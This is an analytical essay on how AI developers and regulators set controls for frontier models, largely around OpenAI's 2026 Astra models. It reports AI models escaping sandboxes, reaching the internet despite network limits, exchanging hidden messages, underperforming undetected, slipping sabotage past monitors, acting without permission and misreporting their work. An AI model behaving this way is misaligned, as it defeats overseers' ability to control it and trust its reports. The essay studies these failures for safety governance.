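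The February controls mostly targeted malicious users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and kept a record of suspicious behaviour for each account. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a programme that piloted wider access for defenders and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

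Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. This time the controls also applied to the company's own staff. OpenAI restricted the model's network access and tools, encrypted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and paused any internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

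OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that combined hour, an AI system working at the purchasing company's upper rate could take 15,000 actions before anyone stopped it. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the systems it monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, citing the attack on Hugging Face as well as the evidence about Astra, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

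On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger controls. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rest got past these refusals, OpenAI added further layers, including software that stops actions it judges unauthorised. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

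The thresholds clearly affected what OpenAI did, causing delays and using computing power. But some of the controls for Critical capability came after the capability. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still only planning the update. It kept developing Astra under security requirements that it had defined only in the preceding weeks. OpenAI can argue that these requirements supplied the missing standard, so its promise to halt no longer applied, but it still wrote that standard while the model was already running. If the controls for Critical had taken nine months to build, starting work on them at February's High rating would have been three months too late.

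### Vague thresholds and company judges

The first route to Critical in cybersecurity requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert-led tests that OpenAI described on 1 September covered one browser and one operating system, and two honest evaluators could disagree about whether that counts as "many". A company that wanted to release a model could use this vagueness to decide that the model had not reached the threshold.

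A threshold set as an exact score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, would have become useless within months. Astra scored 100%, and OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material before, so it had to build a new version of the test from more recent flaws. OpenAI combines scores fixed in advance with a wider judgement of the evidence, which seems reasonable if somebody also decides what to do in cases of doubt. In February and August, it applied the stricter controls because it could not rule out the higher level. This rule probably protects people better than a more precise definition of that level would.

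The complaint that companies judge themselves is harder to answer. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a delay costs the company money. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, approves of the new tracked levels but finds the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies and a procedure for changing the policy in 12.

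Outside testers have found problems that a company missed. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them briefly got onto the internet, and resumed on 1 October with added safeguards. Singh writes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research later reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

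Capability thresholds also don't cover dangers that nobody has named. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions, including that testers can measure it. Some abilities that matter greatly for control, such as undermining safeguards, are on a second list that mainly commits the company to further research. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, relays from the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These are tendencies rather than levels of skill, so capability thresholds would not have stopped the release.

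### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

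thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions, and sees flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy. GovAI thinks it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. Whether the change does good will depend, in its view, on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

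An honest policy gives other people better information than a false one, but they can no longer rely on the pause as a control. If the purchasing company had counted on its supplier to hold back unsafe models, it would now need a measure of its own, such as a right to keep using the older model.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are better than none, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

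### What the European code adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, though companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. For each major risk, providers must develop scenarios of how the harm could occur and define risk tiers based on capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Providers also describe the protections each tier would require.

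Providers then have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. Providers therefore still need a forecast even when their commitments are conditional, and the margin formula suggests why. If a provider expects to reach the next tier in nine months but the protections take 12 months to build, a regulator can see the problem while there is still time to act.

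In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. OpenAI was worried about Astra for almost four weeks before releasing it, so a limit like this could leave out an important period.

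### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A threshold lets developers continue until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires them to show that the system is safe enough before they continue. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training, as well as deployment.

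The developer begins with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and supplies evidence for each. The purchasing company might claim that its new system will not commit the company to a ruinous contract. This would follow if outside lawyers saw every contract, if they recognised every ruinous clause, and if the system could not send a contract without their approval. The second claim depends on the system's drafting skill and the third on its tools, so the company can take both from its specification sheet. If the company has no evidence for any one of the three claims, the argument fails and the system stays switched off.

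This approach is a better default for a system whose capabilities are unknown, because missing evidence counts against using the system. The approach is also slower, and the people who write the argument may want it to succeed. They can leave out a way for the system to cause harm just as easily as the designers of a threshold can.

In September 2026, OpenAI described how it would make a safety case for training new models. thezvi was not sure this would be enough but thought full implementation would be far better than existing practice. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models keep trying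 to break out of the training system, to test whether it can contain models with their capabilities.

Four outside organisations are to assess parts of OpenAI's work alongside its safety cases. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
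- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim is already in some doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its visible reasoning better than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests undetected and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI had not seen it hide messages in ordinary text, and it generally broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor. But a safety case for Astra could not rest on reading its reasoning alone.

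Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

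## Whether controls can be designed without a full specification

Thresholds, forecasts and safety cases require someone to state in advance what a system might be able to do. The 2021 review of AGI research concluded that nobody could accurately forecast the range of risks without such a statement. Other researchers hope to design useful controls with a much shorter statement, or without one.

### Planning only for the next generation

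*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. The approach plans for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, up to the level of the 99th percentile of skilled adults, instead of seeking controls that would work on any AI system, however capable. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

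Designing controls without a full specification depends on an assumption called approximate continuity, that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and research effort. If that is true, each generation of models is similar enough to the next that developers can test their controls on the current one, find out which assumptions were wrong and correct them in time.

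The assumption concerns how capability grows with research effort, not with time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, several generations might arrive within months. Capability would then rise sharply in a short time, but so would research effort, and the assumption would still hold. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety work as well. That may help a developer's own safety team, but a legislature would still need years to pass a law.

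Controls can tolerate some surprises in a model's capabilities, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. If a model suddenly became excellent at one skill, its weaker skills would probably still prevent it from carrying out a complicated plan.

Shah and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the history of technology. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for sudden leaps in measures that people were working hard to improve. They found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but concluded that such leaps were rare. For AI models, David Owen found in 2024 that researchers could extrapolate overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues also looked for tasks on which a new model had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in a single step. They found only a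 few, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and both cases they describe involved roughly ten times as much training compute or more.

This is reasonable evidence that general ability rarely leaps, but weaker evidence that a particular control will work. A 20-point error could be the difference between a system that a reviewer can supervise and one that the reviewer can't. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with the same harness, whereas most of the sudden gains that Shah and colleagues reviewed were no larger than 50 points. This result covers only one set of puzzles, and an outsider who doesn't know how much more compute and research went into Astra cannot tell whether it counts against the assumption.

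### If the change is not gradual

If a new generation of AI systems were far more capable than the last, tests of the old one would provide little evidence about whether the controls still worked. The developer would find out from the new system itself. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that safety margins have to widen as progress becomes less predictable, and that in the extreme case they would be impractically large.

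They discuss two ways this could happen. A new kind of AI could replace present methods and improve at a completely different rate, in which case they would have to reconsider their whole approach. Or somebody outside the company could discover a much better way to prompt or equip a model already on sale, which would immediately give its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles show how much a model's set-up can add, although OpenAI found those settings itself.

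Progress that looks gradual to a developer can also look sudden to its customers. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these are equivalent to increasing compute about 11-fold each year, or 128-fold over two years. A developer that tests its models every few months sees many small improvements, but the purchasing company replaces its system every two years and gets them all at once. It could reduce the surprise by trying each new model on a few old contracts, even when it has no plans to buy.

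The assumption of gradual change also doesn't protect the company from a change in operating mode. Even if the harm the system could do grows smoothly with the number of copies, the company could go from one copy to 100 in an afternoon. Gradual change therefore lets a designer look less far ahead, but the designer still needs every row of the specification sheet.

### Choosing the limits instead of predicting them

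One of the purchasing company's worries was that a system that can program could help an employee get around its checks. The company could try to forecast how well its next system will program, or it could buy one that cannot program. The second option is similar to fitting a relief valve to an aircraft cabin to limit the pressure.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) applies this idea to AI as a whole. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and argues that systems with all three pose the most acute dangers. He would prohibit such systems, at least for now, and have developers build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three or remains under guaranteed human control. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any person but does nothing else.

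A control designer can use one reliable limit in place of many uncertain estimates. If a system can only answer questions, its speed, tools and connections matter much less, however clever it is. But it could give the managing director bad advice, so the designer would still need to estimate how persuasive it is.

Aguirre admits that the three properties are difficult to separate. Pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Some apparently narrow jobs also require broad knowledge. His example is a self-driving car, which needs to understand a good deal about the world to be safe enough. A system that buys steel might similarly need to understand tariffs, strikes and the weather.

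Aguirre would also cap the total compute behind any model's output, initially at $10^{27}$ calculations. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but the relationship between them changes. He cites a study in which the compute needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to the most capable models, after five years a developer could do with $10^{27}$ calculations what would have taken nearly $10^{29}$ at the start. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold, and would need measurements and forecasts to know by how much.

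### How well the limits hold

Developers can try to remove a capability after training, which researchers call unlearning, or leave the relevant text out of the training data. Shah and colleagues write that removal "has so far remained elusive technically" and may damage useful abilities too much to be practical. In 2025, Stephen Casper and colleagues observed that the best unlearning methods meant to resist tampering withstood only several hundred steps of further training aimed at restoring the capability.

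Leaving text about a dangerous subject out of the training data seems to work better than methods applied after training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as those methods did. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. Researchers do not yet know which other capabilities they can withhold in this way. Persuasion would probably be much harder to withhold, because people try to persuade each other in almost every kind of text. A system may also be able to look up knowledge it lacks, so how well this control works depends on the system's tools.

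Limits on autonomy can fail too. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had set this limit itself and had good reason to enforce it.

A company that relies on a limit therefore has to check it, and a low test score is again imperfect evidence. Suppose a supplier has tried to remove its system's programming skill, and the company thinks such attempts fail 30% of the time. If a test would reveal any remaining skill only half the time, a low score reduces the chance that the skill is still there from 30% to about 18%. The same result left a 33% chance in the contract test, where the starting chance was 50%, so limiting a capability and testing for it work better together than either does alone.

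### Controls that depend little on capability

The company's reviewer can keep up only with a slow system. Suppose instead that the company keeps its purchasing money in a separate account, from which the bank pays out no more than $500,000 a month. The system cannot spend more than that, however fast it is and however many copies the company runs, so the designer can leave most of the specification sheet blank. But the limit protects the company only if the system cannot persuade the bank to raise it and cannot lose money in some other way, such as by signing a contract with a huge penalty clause.

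Limits on access, similarly, might work equally well for a wide range of systems and then fail for one that was very good at hacking or persuasion. Shah and colleagues suggest offering models with dangerous capabilities only to vetted users. Checking whether a user has been vetted doesn't require knowing how capable the model is, but the limit depends on the model being unable to gain unauthorized access or persuade a vetted user to misuse their access.

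Aguirre proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems, so that the developer pays for the harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. A court would not have to work out what went wrong inside a system that nobody fully understands. The law also would not have to specify the system's capabilities, since the developer, who knows most about them, would have a financial reason to find out. But in his scheme, developers could escape strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, so somebody would still have to assess those properties.

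Liability also depends on the developer being able to pay for most of the damage its system could do. A company with $50 billion that might cause $1 trillion of harm stands to lose only 5% of that amount. Aguirre recognises that lawsuits take years and may end in fines too small to matter to the largest companies. He therefore wants executives to be personally liable as well, and thinks preventing large-scale harm ultimately requires regulation.

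Incident reporting can uncover dangers that nobody had thought to specify. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same purchasing system, and each has a one in 1,000 chance every month of a particular failure. A single company would wait 83 years, on average, to see it, but if all of them shared their reports, they would see it about once a month. This works only if people notice the incidents and the first ones are small enough to recover from. Even the developer can take a while to notice them. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and said it might find more incidents.

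A way to stop a system helps against almost any fault, because nobody has to understand the fault first. Aguirre would let judges order a halt to AI activity that endangers the public. He also describes chips that run a model only while an authority keeps renewing its licence, so stopping the model does not depend on a command reaching the system in time.

How much harm a stop prevents still depends on how fast people react and how fast the system works. Mint reports that in the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A stop also works only if no copy of the system is running elsewhere.

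With controls like these, the company needs to know much less about how well its system drafts contracts, but it still needs to know whether the system can hack, persuade people or copy itself. Several of the controls rely on the same few assumptions about these abilities, so the company should not treat the controls as independent layers of protection. For example, a system that was good enough at hacking might get around the access limit, hide the incident and keep a copy running elsewhere.

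### Predicting actions and limiting outcomes

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a more basic reason to doubt that any specification could be enough. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. In his proof, a person who could predict every decision the system would make could also make those decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

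The proof has a gap, because someone who couldn't work out the system's decisions unaided might still predict them by running an exact copy of it. The conclusion is still plausible in practice. Yampolskiy (2020) adds in *On Controllability of AI* that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

A spectator who cannot guess a strong chess program's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will beat a human opponent. Shah and colleagues report that the best chess program of 2024 had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. The gap implies an expected win rate of 98.8% for the program. The spectator would also know that every move would be legal if the software running the game rejected illegal moves.

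A control usually needs the second kind of knowledge. Let $A$ be the set of actions a system can take, $H(a)$ the harm from action $a$, and $h$ the most harm that people are willing to accept. The control is sufficient if

$$\max_{a \in A} H(a) \le h$$

A control can limit the outcome even if nobody knows which action the system will choose. The bank's monthly limit does this for payments, although no one at the bank can predict any individual order. Yampolskiy's proof concerns the choice of action, so it does not rule out limiting the outcome.

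It does make limiting the outcome harder, because the designer has to know what is in $A$. A system cleverer than its designers may find actions they did not know were possible, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did when they found a way to exchange messages. Yampolskiy similarly warns that a worst-case scenario may leave out dangers nobody has thought of.

Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs can provide some of these guarantees, for example by showing that a person can always shut a program down. Such proofs are currently possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties. A large AI model is too big, but the software that enforces a payment limit might be short enough, which is a good reason to put the limit in a simple component outside the model.

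Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and says that limits on what it can do are temporary measures at best. At the other extreme, he accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He leaves the cases in between for future work, and the purchasing company's system is one of them. Even a control that only halved the company's losses could easily be worth buying.

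He writes that there is "no such thing as partial safety" for threats to humanity's existence. He is right that small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of extinction each year becomes almost 10% over a century. But a 1% chance each year becomes 63%, so a control that cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% would greatly reduce the danger, even though the remaining risk would still be too high.

### A more capable model that behaved worse

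A designer with a complete and accurate list of a system's capabilities would still not know how the system tends to use them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests had found that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits its users set. It acted without permission, misreported its work, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

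The improvement and the problem may be related. The new model was less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are deliberate restrictions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to find the right balance. A sheet that listed only capabilities would have recorded the model's persistence only as higher reliability.

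"Good behaviour" also needs more than one row, because a model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. Mint reports that the UK's AISI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Yet OpenAI had found that the model generally broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor. The designer therefore has to choose which tendencies matter for the job.

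The company can try to measure such tendencies, or it can choose controls that do not depend on them. An instruction to spend no more than $500,000 a month works only if the system obeys it, but the bank's limit works even on a disobedient system, as long as the system lacks the skill to get around it. The company can at least test that skill by asking the system to try on a dummy account, whereas a tendency to exceed its authority may not appear until the system is doing real work.
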